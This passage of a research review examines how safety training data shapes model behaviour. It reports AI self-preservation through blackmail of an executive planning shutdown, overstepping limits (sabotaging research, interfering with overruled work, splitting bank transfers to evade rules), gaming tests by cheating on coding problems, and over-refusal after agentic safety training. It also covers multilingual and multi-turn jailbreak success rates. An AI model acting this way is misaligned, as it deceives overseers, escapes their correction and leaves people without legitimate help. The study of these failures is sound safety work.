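| Answered harmful prompts from SorryBench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The matched examples were far more effective, even though there were about 90 times fewer of them, but the model also answered more harmful requests. The experiment exaggerates the problem, because no developer would release a model that refuses 96% of school maths problems. Another limitation is that the researchers detected refusals by looking for particular phrases. But these limitations are unlikely to explain such large differences, which show why ordinary helpfulness data may fail to balance red-team data. Chehbouni and colleagues noticed that many of Anthropic's helpfulness conversations were about subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, and these do little to teach a model which questions about crime are harmless.

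The form of the refusal also matters. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) divides a typical refusal into a statement that the model won't help and an explanation of why. Training on the explanations alone reduced false refusals and rarely made the model less safe. This lends some support to Bai and colleagues' original hope that a model could learn to reason with people instead of turning them away.

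### Languages and local harms

Bai and colleagues used American workers partly because spot checks suggested that the wider international pool on Mechanical Turk produced worse data, though they did not study this systematically. As a result, when someone in one of their examples asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, the model answered with American law and public opinion.

English still dominates safety data. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 count in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were entirely in English. Early tests showed that safety training could transfer badly to other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Yong, Menghini and Bach translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards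 rose from under 1% to 79%.

The gap has narrowed since then. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a test of Llama 3.1 8B with 75 harmful prompts in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, or 35 out of 375. With only 75 English prompts, the true English rate could be as high as about 4%. The same 75 requests appeared in every language, so the 375 results are not independent, and the small model that judged the answers may have made more mistakes in some languages than in others. Even so, the count of unsafe answers was higher in all five languages than in English.

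Models may also resist single requests more easily than attacks spread over several turns. Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru (2026), in *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets*, cite a recent replication in which commercial models resisted most single translated attacks but gave harmful answers to multi-turn attacks roughly 42% to 71% of the time. Multi-turn attacks can work in English too, so not all of this is a language gap. Onuoha and colleagues argue that developers fixed the weakness that was easiest to test, and that the data needed to find the others seldom exists.

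An audit of 20 datasets that covered Hausa, Swahili or French found no Hausa or Swahili material about self-harm or sexual content that native speakers had written. Some text that its creators described as native had been machine-translated from English, and several apparently separate datasets reused the same text. One project handled Hausa and Swahili in the same way, but its Swahili translations comfortably met its quality standard while one set of Hausa translations did not. Data described as covering 14 languages can therefore serve speakers of some of them much better than others.

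Filters that screen models' inputs and outputs have the same weakness. Some recent ones cover 17 or even 119 languages, but much of their data is machine-translated from English, as *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* explains. Translation doesn't add harms that the original writers didn't know about, such as a slur or rumour that is dangerous in one country but has no English equivalent.

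Wider participation helps with this. In 2024, people wrote red-team prompts in eight languages for a dataset called Aya Red-teaming, which separates harms that are common everywhere from those specific to a place. Language models can also supply some local detail. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a collection of more than a million prompts in 44 languages, all generated by language models from a small set of English prompts. The versions adapted to local culture exposed failures that the direct translations didn't. But because the method starts from harms that somebody described in English, it may miss some local ones.

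More refusals in a language don't necessarily mean more safety. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a literature review, describes tests in 12 Indic languages where asking for answers in a strict format increased refusals without stopping the attacks.

Even raters who speak the language can miss harms aimed at groups they don't belong to. Weidinger and colleagues had people judge red-team conversations about their own gender or ethnic group, and had outsiders judge some of them too. Group members said the model had broken the hate speech rule in 50% of cases, and outsiders in 41%. The difference for stereotypes was too small to be reliable. Members tended to notice indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes that outsiders let pass. A developer who hires only outsiders would therefore collect labels that look normal but are too lenient.

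### Harms that logs seldom contain

Red-teamers are meant to behave differently from ordinary users, so a mismatch between their prompts and real use is partly intentional. It gives developers more examples of requests that are rare among the conversations users flag. In Weidinger and colleagues' comparison, three groups covering crime, requests for help with malicious acts, and drugs or explosives made up 45% of Anthropic's red-team conversations but under 4% of those flagged by real users. The malicious-acts group alone contained 797 red-team conversations and 13 flagged ones. At the rate found in the flagged conversations, a developer would need about 194,000 of them to find 797 such requests.

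People tend to report a model when it has annoyed or failed them, so the flagged conversations are not a random sample of use. Someone who got the illegal advice they wanted has no reason to complain. The true share of malicious requests could therefore be higher or lower than these figures imply, but such requests are plausibly rare in ordinary logs too.

This argument for red-teaming holds only for harms that the workers think of and are willing to write about. Self-harm was among the less common subjects in Anthropic's tagged sample, and it is rare in public logs too. A developer would find few examples in either source without looking for them specifically.

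Weidinger and colleagues tried to fix this by giving people assignments. For *STAR*, 225 red-teamers held 8,360 conversations. They received randomly generated instructions specifying the rule to break, how aggressive to be, the kind of use to imitate and sometimes which demographic group to target. They still chose their own topics within those limits. They were paid for their time, so they had no reason to rush. The resulting conversations followed the instructions closely. Medical subjects made up 14% of the *STAR* conversations in the comparison, against less than 4% of Anthropic's, and *STAR* had many more conversations about race and gender. Its conversations were no more repetitive than those from projects with open-ended instructions.

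Assignments can only direct red-teamers to areas that someone has already listed. None of the 3,976 *STAR* conversations in the comparison fell into the group for software and image analysis, where real users had flagged 426. The researchers suggest that part of the mismatch came from their red-teamers being unable to upload documents, as users of a real product often can.

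## When safety data covers chat but the model does other work

Results from 2022 gave some reason to hope that developers wouldn't need safety data for every kind of work. InstructGPT could answer questions about code and follow some instructions in languages other than English, though both were rare in its training data. Ouyang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and InstructGPT in French for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 replied with more story ideas in French, while InstructGPT wrote the story. They also asked both models what a list was for in a short program. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, while InstructGPT gave an explanation that was nearly right.

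The researchers suggested that the model had learned a general habit of following instructions. This mattered because having people supervise every task would be "prohibitively expensive". At the estimated price per comparison for Llama 2, for example, collecting 50,000 comparisons for each of 100 tasks would cost about $28 million.

However, the researchers did not measure how often this worked, and they chose the prompts to illustrate it. The model also failed on some simple requests in English. When they asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories. The researchers suspected that the model had not learned to question false premises because few training prompts contained them.

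InstructGPT also followed instructions when the researchers asked for toxic text, and its output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. If a model still follows instructions in a new kind of work but its caution doesn't carry over, it becomes both more useful and more dangerous there.

### Why Claude 4 misbehaved as an agent

Anthropic investigated a failure of this kind in "Teaching Claude Why", published in May 2026. The study used three fictional tests in which a model acts as an agent and can reach its goal by doing something unethical. In the best known, the model handles a company's email and is told to serve American interests. It learns from the messages that an executive called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Models that failed the test threatened to reveal the affair. In the other two tests, the model could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

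The researchers considered three explanations. The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless might have accidentally rewarded the behaviour. It might have spread from other training, such as the tasks used to improve Claude's abilities. Or the safety data might have had a gap, so that Claude never learned how to behave as an agent in a dilemma and fell back on habits from pretraining.

They now think the gap was largely responsible, because the safety data was nearly all chat. Pretraining text includes a lot of science fiction about AIs that turn on people. A long prompt about an affair and a planned shutdown resembles the opening of such a story, and a model trained to continue text may continue it by having the AI turn on people.

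Two experiments support this explanation. In a version of the sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when the prompt gave the AI a random name instead of "Claude", though it still misbehaved quite often as Claude. This suggests that safety training had partly attached good behaviour to a particular character. The researchers also took a base model, which had only been pretrained, and trained it on 14 million tokens of stories about well-behaved AIs before giving it ordinary chat training. It misbehaved much less than a model that hadn't been trained on the stories, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or the other tests.

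The researchers' case against the other two explanations is weaker. They argue that if training had caused the problem, more training should have made it worse, but misbehaviour fell during reinforcement learning. However, they tested this on a smaller model, using only harmlessness tasks. The result makes it unlikely that harmlessness training taught Claude to blackmail people, but it doesn't rule out an effect from the coding, maths and other tasks in Claude 4's full training. The stories don't show what caused the problem either, because new stories could improve a model's behaviour even if old ones weren't the cause.

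### Training close to the test

The most obvious remedy was to train the model on examples of good behaviour in situations very similar to the tests. The researchers had Claude generate tens of thousands of scenarios in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They collected responses, used an AI judge to remove any in which the model chose the unethical option, and trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. The average rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

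Filtering the responses with Anthropic's existing reward model worked even worse than using the AI judge. The researchers think this reward model, like Claude itself, was a poor guide to good behaviour in these situations. This would make sense if the reward model was trained mostly on comparisons about chat, since reward models are unreliable on unfamiliar material.

The researchers then changed the responses while keeping the same kind of scenario. They generated the new responses with instructions telling the model to think carefully about its role, be open about what it was doing and respect rules even while arguing against them, then removed these instructions before training. The AI refused to misbehave in both the old and the new transcripts, but in the new ones it more often explained its ethical reasons. The best version cut misbehaviour to about 3%.

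| Data used to train Claude Sonnet 4 further | Approximate size in tokens | Average misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Good behaviour in scenarios close to the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with reasons for the behaviour | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

These reasons appeared in the visible response because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode. The comparison also gave the same result when they cut some of the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so differences in dataset size don't explain it.

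### Advice instead of action

The most surprising row of the table is the last one, the advice dataset, in which a person has the dilemma and the AI only talks to them about it. In one example, a security architect for a power grid wants to let automated defences act on a larger part of the network without human approval, because attackers are moving too fast for the staff. Claude declines to pick a number, asks what caused an earlier automated response to cut power to 47,000 customers, and suggests ways to speed up the approval process without removing it. The AI uses no tools, faces no threat to itself and has no opportunity for blackmail.

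Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the tests. The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

The result depended on how the answers were written, not just on their subject. Claude wrote the dataset in several steps, and in the last it rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's document describing how Claude should think and behave. Without this rewriting, misbehaviour was 19%, almost as high as before training. Leaving out a step that improved the prompts raised it only to 2%, an increase within the margin of error.

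Better answers may therefore account for some of the 28-fold saving. For the scenarios close to the tests, the researchers describe adding instructions and filtering, but not this final rewriting. A fairer comparison would rewrite both sets of answers the same way. The experiment still shows that a small set of chats can change how a model acts with tools, if the answers are good enough.

### How training on a test can hide a problem

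A test of three scenarios is useful because it indicates how the model behaves in many untested situations. Training on scenarios like those three can make the test misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves 22% of the time in each of 100 kinds of situation, and a developer tests three of them. If training eliminates the problem in those three and changes nothing elsewhere, the test no longer detects any misbehavior, but the average rate across all 100 falls only to about 21%.

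Something similar seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on scenarios close to the tests. Its blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. The two models differed in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison. In the controlled experiments, training close to the tests also did not improve results on the automated assessment.

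Anthropic still considers direct training sensible for a narrow fault, such as weakness to one attack, but it is risky when the test represents a wider failure. The advice dataset is so unlike the tests that a good score after training on it is more likely to reflect a general improvement.

### Tools that the model never uses

The researchers also tried making their existing chat data look more like agentic work. They took prompts containing harmful requests, left the user's words unchanged, and added tool descriptions and longer, more varied background instructions. The tools were never useful for answering the request, and every conversation included a human. Reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these prompts reduced misbehaviour in the agentic tests faster than training on the plain versions.

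The study's introduction calls the reduction substantial, but the detailed results call it "small but significant", which seems the safer description. The researchers changed the tools and the background instructions together, so the experiment can't show how much the tools contributed. The result is still encouraging for developers with many chat prompts, because they can add this kind of variety without asking anyone to write new requests.

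### How far the advice result extends

Anthropic notes that its three tests cover specific kinds of harm and that even the broader assessment can't rule out others. Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the original tests therefore doesn't guarantee safety. Most experiments used small and medium-sized Claude models, and Anthropic acknowledges that larger ones may respond differently. It doesn't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its reinforcement learning tasks reward cheating. It also warns that other companies' models and training systems may produce different results.

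Some outside evidence supports this. A model card hosted by FriendliAI describes a test on Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, that varied the share of difficult advice in a training set of fixed size. Misbehaviour on the agentic tests fell from 65.5% with no advice to 38.7% with a 10% share, 25.3% with 20% and 19.5% with 40%. Adding the first 10% therefore helped far more than going from 20% to 40%. In a separate test, where an agent is under pressure to meet a performance target, violations fell from 37.2% to 15.4%. A model card is a weak source, but the fall at each step makes a chance result less likely.

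Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method for Gemini 3 Flash. It trained the model on single exchanges in which a user asks for difficult advice, then tested it on email agent tasks, tasks under performance pressure and long conversations. The training improved results on all the tests, by amounts the team calls mild to significant, with little apparent loss of ability.

The team also found that examples that are sensible individually can teach a bad habit together. The team wrote examples in which the model asked for clarification of vague requests, to encourage it to check what users wanted. The trained model then asked for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?", because the data contained too few cases where asking was unnecessary. Mixing in ordinary chat data helped with problems of this kind.

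*Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, describes OpenAI's test of a similar idea using reinforcement learning. The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness, fairness and caution about risks. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the new one did better on 44 of 53 other tests, by an average of 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three tests showed a significant decline.

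In a stricter experiment, all the new conversations were about health. The model trained on them improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. One test used programming problems that the model could appear to solve only by cheating, and its score for not cheating rose from 0.14 to 0.40. The model can't simply have memorised how to behave in such problems, because none of the training conversations involved programming.

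The researchers also kept the varied conversations from the first experiment but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the chosen traits. The model did not improve significantly on any of the ten tests they checked. The prompts were the same, so the difference came from what the training rewarded. This implies that, for a developer buying human comparisons, the instructions given to annotators may matter as much as the range of prompts they see.

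Some of the improvement came with more refusals. The new model refused 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%, and also refused more often in the safety tests. But when the researchers looked only at cases where neither model refused, the new one still did better on 19 of 20 tests.

### The same examples can teach different lessons

A set of examples may fit several principles, and a model has to generalise from one of them. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues show that developers can influence which one by training the model on documents that discuss its model spec, a description of how the developer wants it to behave. Claude's constitution is one such spec. This midtraining happens after pretraining but before the model learns from example conversations.

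The researchers illustrated this by giving two copies of a small Llama model documents about different specs. Both specs included the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a liking for affordable things and the other by a liking for American things. The researchers then trained both models on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model tended to prefer affordable options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

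Safety data can be ambiguous in the same way. If every example shows a model politely declining a harmful request in a chat, the model might learn to avoid helping with harm, or it might learn only to give a certain kind of reply to a certain kind of message. Both lessons produce the same answers in chat, but only the first helps much when the model is working in someone's email and finds an opportunity for blackmail.

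To test this, the researchers wrote a spec about how an AI should respond to being replaced. It explained how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why good ends may not justify harmful means. They trained two Qwen models on documents about the spec, then on single-exchange conversations without tools. In the agentic tests, which were like Anthropic's, a model learns from a company's email that it may be replaced.

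| Training | Qwen2.5-32B: misbehaviour | Qwen3-32B: misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Spec documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Training on both the documents and the conversations worked much better than training on either alone. After training on 41 million tokens of documents, the models needed 10 to 60 times less conversation data to match the results of conversations alone. The reduction in data is smaller if one counts the documents, though a language model can write them. With the largest amounts of conversation data that included written reasoning, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents. Both versions almost never misbehaved at that point, so a harder test would be needed to tell them apart.

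The spec's content also affected the results. Explaining the values behind five bare rules helped, and so did breaking them into more detailed rules. With the bare rules, Qwen2.5 distorted its own safety policies to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Detailed rules reduced this to 12% and explanations to 2%. This fits Anthropic's finding that examples work better when they include reasons.

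### When the documents made no difference

OpenAI got a less encouraging result from a related method. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) had tested whether training a model on text about badly behaved AIs makes it behave badly, and whether text about well-behaved AIs helps. In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026), OpenAI researchers used documents from that project to train a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs making good choices, another on the same number about AIs making bad choices, and a third on neither set. They then trained all three in mathematical reasoning and coding.

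On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the models ranked in the expected order, and the one trained on documents about good AIs did best. In most chat tests, the two kinds of document had similar effects. In tests where the models acted as agents, the three did not differ significantly on average.

This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results. Anthropic cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The amount of text probably doesn't explain the difference, since OpenAI used about 340 million tokens and Anthropic's largest sets were about as big.

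However, the documents and the later training differed. OpenAI's documents described AIs choosing between good and bad actions in fictional scenarios, while many of Anthropic's discussed the principles behind Claude's behaviour. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, while Anthropic used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. Li and colleagues' results suggest why the difference in training might matter, since their documents had little effect without accompanying example conversations. Nobody has yet tested both kinds of document under the same conditions.

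Google DeepMind's experience also suggests that midtraining on documents is hard to use. The team spent many weeks without getting good results, and its early models could describe the traits in the documents before they reliably showed them in conversation. Documents eventually helped on most of the team's tests, but training on conversations was more dependable.

### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

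Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured the gap between chat and agentic work directly in *Behavior Beyond Text*. They gave five open models requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. Each harmful request had a chat version and a matching version in which the model could use tools, such as one that changes a student's grade. They then checked how often a model that had refused a request in chat made an unsafe tool call in the matching version.

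| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those followed by an unsafe call when tools were available |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost the same share of requests in chat but differed greatly once they had tools. A developer who tested only chat would have thought they were about equally safe. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks, because it made a tool call for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

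The versions with tools also included instructions to use particular tools, so some of the gap may come from the different wording. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, avoided this problem by keeping the prompts and rules identical. Their models worked for a simulated bank that limited each transfer to $1,000 and prohibited splitting a larger sum to get around it. The requests were ordinary, with no attempt to trick the model.

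Without tools, Llama 3.1 never recommended breaking the rules, but with tools it broke or tried to break them in 12% to 85% of cases, depending on the kind of request. In one example, it correctly refused a $2,000 transfer in chat but made two $1,000 transfers when it had tools. Mistral 7B broke the rules in up to 76% of cases with tools, though it also gave some bad advice without them. The experiment isolates the effect of tools well, but it covers one task and two older models.

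A model can even attempt a forbidden action and refuse it in the same conversation. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six models from leading developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, on work in six regulated fields. All six sometimes refused in their final message after attempting the forbidden action. This happened 219 times even when the background instructions told the model to check that each action was appropriate. Changing those instructions shifted the share of runs with no attempt at a forbidden action by 21 percentage points for the least affected model and 57 for the most affected.

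These studies show that a refusal in chat is poor evidence of what a model will do with tools. None of them examined the models' training data, so they can't show that a shortage of agentic examples caused the gap.

### Adding agentic safety data

The direct solution is to train on agentic safety examples, but this can make the model less useful. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model's score on a test of multi-turn tool use fell from 64% to 17% after training on AgentAlign, a set of such examples. The model had learned to refuse or avoid using tools. AgentAlign's original evaluation had shown very little loss, but it used easier tasks. This is a new form of over-refusal, and a developer who measured only harmful actions would judge the training a success.

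Not every agentic task needs its own examples, though. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes defences set up with 55 tasks involving computer files, then tested on eight other kinds of tool, including databases, online shops and a code-hosting service. Harmful attempts succeeded against the unprotected agents 41% to 63% of the time. One defence, MAGE, reduced this to 16% to 34%, and the paper's own method did better in nearly every case. Some of the defences gave the agent a record of past safety lessons instead of changing the model, so this is only partly evidence about training data. The results do suggest that safety behaviour may transfer more easily between tools than from chat to tools.

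*AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 groups of related tasks, some legitimate and some with a hidden harm. No agent both did the authorised work consistently well and reliably blocked the hidden harms.

### Long conversations and new situations

Single exchanges can't reveal some problems, such as a model abandoning a correct answer whenever the user pushes back. Google DeepMind's team therefore used an AI to pressure Gemini over five turns, changing its approach as the conversation developed. In another test, Gemini played a therapist while a second model played a client whose delusions grew worse. Training on single exchanges of advice made Gemini less likely to confirm the delusions, so some of what it learned carried over to longer conversations.

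Later training can also change how a model treats people. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 small models to please simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement to do harmful things, and measured how much more the models encouraged these users than others. Larger models were less likely to exploit such users when acting as a life coach, but more likely to when acting as a general chatbot giving advice. Most standard safety tests run before this training didn't predict which models would behave harmfully after it. The users were simulated and the models were small, but the reversal suggests that a model's safety in one role may not hold in another.

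New scenarios have also exposed problems in models that pass the original blackmail tests. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues placed 12 models in a fictional AI laboratory, where each had objected to an experiment and the project's leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the work in 11 of 20 runs. Claude Opus 4.5, which had scored 0% on Anthropic's original tests, blocked or changed the work without permission in 8 of 20 runs, but always told the team what it had done. The researchers had refined the scenario partly by trying it on these two models, so the rates are probably higher than in a randomly chosen situation.

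## What a thousand curated examples can teach

Anthropic's advice dataset was small, but the model trained on it had already been through a lot of other fine-tuning. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) started with the 65-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA, which had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned it on exactly 1,000 demonstrations. They used no comparisons, reward model or reinforcement learning. LIMA stands for "Less Is More for Alignment", and by alignment the researchers mostly meant getting a model to answer as a good assistant would. Safety was a small part of that.

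### Choosing the thousand examples

The researchers wanted prompts that differed from one another and answers that all sounded like the same helpful assistant. They collected 750 examples from websites where people answer questions or write stories, and described the other 250 as written by hand. This slightly overstates how much they wrote, because 50 of the 250 were lightly edited examples from Super-Natural Instructions, an existing collection of tasks.

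| Source | Examples | Average tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit story prompts | 150 | 274 |
| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers | 200 | 334 |

Stack Exchange has 179 question-and-answer communities, the most popular of which is about programming. To keep the largest from dominating, the researchers sampled with a "temperature" of 3, which normally means choosing each community in proportion to the cube root of its size. A community with a thousand times as many questions as another then comes up only ten times as often. They took the top answer to each question if its score was at least 10, and dropped answers that were too short or too long, used the first person or referred to other answers. For wikiHow, they picked a category and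 then an article within it. They chose the Reddit stories by hand because popular Reddit posts are often jokes.

The researchers wrote 200 prompts themselves, drawing on their own interests and those of their friends. They began many of their answers by acknowledging the question, because early experiments suggested that a consistent format improved the model. These examples make up about a tenth of the training text by length, while wikiHow articles make up almost half.

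LIMA used human preferences, although it used no comparisons. Stack Exchange readers had already done much of the sorting for free by voting on answers. A score on the site is an answer's upvotes minus its downvotes, so the 400 answers LIMA took from it had received at least 4,000 upvotes in total.

### How LIMA compared with other models

The test set had 300 prompts, 70 from Reddit and 230 written by a second group of the researchers. The two groups had talked beforehand, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their prompts reflect some shared ideas. Crowdworkers compared an answer from LIMA with one from another model and chose the significantly better one, or marked that neither was significantly better.

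The best-known result is that LIMA's answers were "either equivalent or strictly preferred" to GPT-4's in 43% of cases. "Equivalent" covers every case where the worker thought neither answer was significantly better. *MetaAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, separates the ties from the wins:

| Other model | LIMA significantly better | Neither | Other model significantly better |
|---|---|---|---|
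| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% |

Counted the same way, GPT-4 was equivalent or better in 82% of cases. By the post's estimate, workers who always had to choose would have preferred LIMA to GPT-4 29% of the time, to Claude 34%, to Bard 45%, to DaVinci003 54% and to Alpaca 64%.

The comparison between LIMA and Alpaca is the most informative, because both started from the same pretrained LLaMA. Alpaca was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples generated by a language model, yet it clearly lost to LIMA, which was fine-tuned on a thousand chosen ones. LIMA's lead over DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, is less certain. The percentages correspond to 132 wins and 105 losses, and two equally good models would produce a gap that large a little under 10% of the time. DaVinci003 also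 had different pretraining, so the result can't show which fine-tuning method was better.

Zhou and colleagues also graded 50 of LIMA's answers themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to do what the prompt asked. Of 20 answers to prompts unlike anything in the training set, nine were excellent and four failed. That is a good sign for generalisation, though 20 answers are too few to detect anything but a large drop in quality.

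### Variety, quality and quantity

*LIMA* helps explain the result with experiments on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. ChatGPT graded each model's answers for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 6. A model trained on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions did significantly better than one trained on 2,000 wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. Removing the quality filters from the Stack Exchange data lowered the grade by half a point. Training on up to 16 times as much filtered data did not raise it.

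This last result is narrower than the claim it is often cited to support, that more data is unnecessary. All the extra examples came from Stack Exchange, so they added quantity without adding many new kinds of request. The grader scored only helpfulness, so its scores might not have reflected gains in accuracy or caution. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still presents LIMA as evidence that fewer, more diverse examples can improve generalisation, but the experiments support the benefit of diversity better than the benefit of using fewer examples.

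Two small additions to the training data had large effects. The original set contained no conversations longer than one exchange, and LIMA stopped following the user's request within three exchanges in 6 of 10 test conversations. The researchers then added 30 longer dialogues, writing 10 themselves and adapting 20 from Stack Exchange comments. Failures fell from 15 of 42 replies to 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Adding six examples with formatting requirements also greatly improved the model's structured documents. It could then write a marketing plan with the requested headings, although the data contained no marketing plans.

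A few examples that fill a gap in coverage can therefore help more than thousands of a familiar kind. But the researchers had to notice each gap first. They could spot bad formatting as soon as they asked the model for an answer in that format, whereas a gap in its caution may go unnoticed until someone makes a dangerous request that exposes it.

### Thirteen safety examples

The training set included 13 prompts with some toxic or malicious content. Zhou and colleagues wrote answers that declined all or part of each request and explained why. Dai and colleagues list 14 categories of harm, so 13 examples are too few to include one for each.

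The researchers tested LIMA on 30 potentially sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its answers safe. Ten of the prompts had malicious intent, and LIMA answered six of those safely, so it must have answered 18 of the other 20 safely.

Thirty prompts leave a lot of uncertainty. If p is the share of safe answers and n the number of prompts, a standard 95% range for the true rate, the Wilson interval, is

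[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 - p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96. For 24 safe answers out of 30, the range is 63% to 90%, so LIMA could have been failing on one sensitive prompt in ten or on more than one in three. For the ten malicious prompts, it is 31% to 83%. Even 30 safe answers out of 30 would have been compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. These ranges also assume that the prompts are a random sample of sensitive requests. The researchers had written most of the test set themselves, and real users or determined attackers would ask different things.

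LIMA handled openly improper requests best. It refused to give a celebrity's address, and told someone who wanted to break up a colleague's relationship that this would be unethical. It was more likely to fail when the harmful intent was implicit. One user complained that a neighbour's dog kept waking the baby, and planned to slip something into the dog's food in a way that would "look natural". LIMA recommended a sedating medicine and explained how to give it. It began its answer by claiming to have used the drug on dogs before, as a forum poster might.

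### Eighty answers about values

Two years earlier, Solaiman and Dennison of OpenAI had used only 80 questions and answers to change how GPT-3 handled sensitive subjects (*Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, 2021). They chose eight categories, including health, injustice, relationships and terrorism, and wrote down the position the model should take on each. On human characteristics, for example, it should treat beauty as subjective and oppose unhealthy standards.

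Seventy of the questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten, such as "What makes a person beautiful?", addressed categories where the model had done badly at first. A professional writer followed written guidelines to answer each of the 80 questions in 40 to 340 words. For the ten targeted questions, the writer also had an outline of what the answer should contain.

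To check whether good writing would improve the model regardless of the values it expressed, Solaiman and Dennison trained other copies on 100 passages of similar length from books and Wikipedia. On an automatic measure of toxicity, these control models scored better than the original models but worse than the values-trained ones, so good prose explained only part of the improvement. Human raters also found that the values-trained models followed the intended positions better, and the effect was strongest in the largest models. Most measures of general ability changed by no more than one percentage point.

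Of the 40 test questions, 34 had no similar question in the training data, so the model had generalised beyond the particular answers. But the test was in American English, used the same question-and-answer format as the training, and drew all its questions from the eight chosen categories. Nobody tried to trick the model into misbehaving. A separate test of word associations gave mixed results, and some of the smaller values-trained models still associated Muslims with terrorism.

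Solaiman and Dennison suspected that GPT-3 was drawing on pretraining text that already showed the desired behaviour. They speculated that as models grew exponentially, the same change would take steadily fewer examples.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues turned a similar idea into the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gains nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, while alignment teaches it which of the many styles of text it has seen to use when talking to people. On this view, the pretrained model can already produce good answers, along with many other kinds of text, and fine-tuning teaches it to produce the kind an assistant would give. If this is right, they argue, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune the model.

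The LessWrong post accepts that the hypothesis would be important if true, but argues that LIMA's results don't support it strongly. It objects to how the researchers counted ties, and points out that they ran no standard benchmarks and tested only LIMA on the 30 sensitive prompts. Without results for GPT-4 or Claude on the same prompts, readers can't tell whether 80% is good. The post compares the researchers to people who design a code and declare it secure because they can't break it themselves.

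Some readers thought this was too harsh. One replied that human evaluation is generally better than benchmarks, which may be poorly designed or have leaked into the training data, and that GPT-4 was an unusually high bar because it was the best model available. Another noted that two of the benchmarks named in the post, MMLU and HellaSwag, measure abilities that alignment training wouldn't be expected to improve. These are fair points about how helpfulness was evaluated, but they don't address the complaint about safety, since giving the other models the same 30 prompts would have taken only a few hours.

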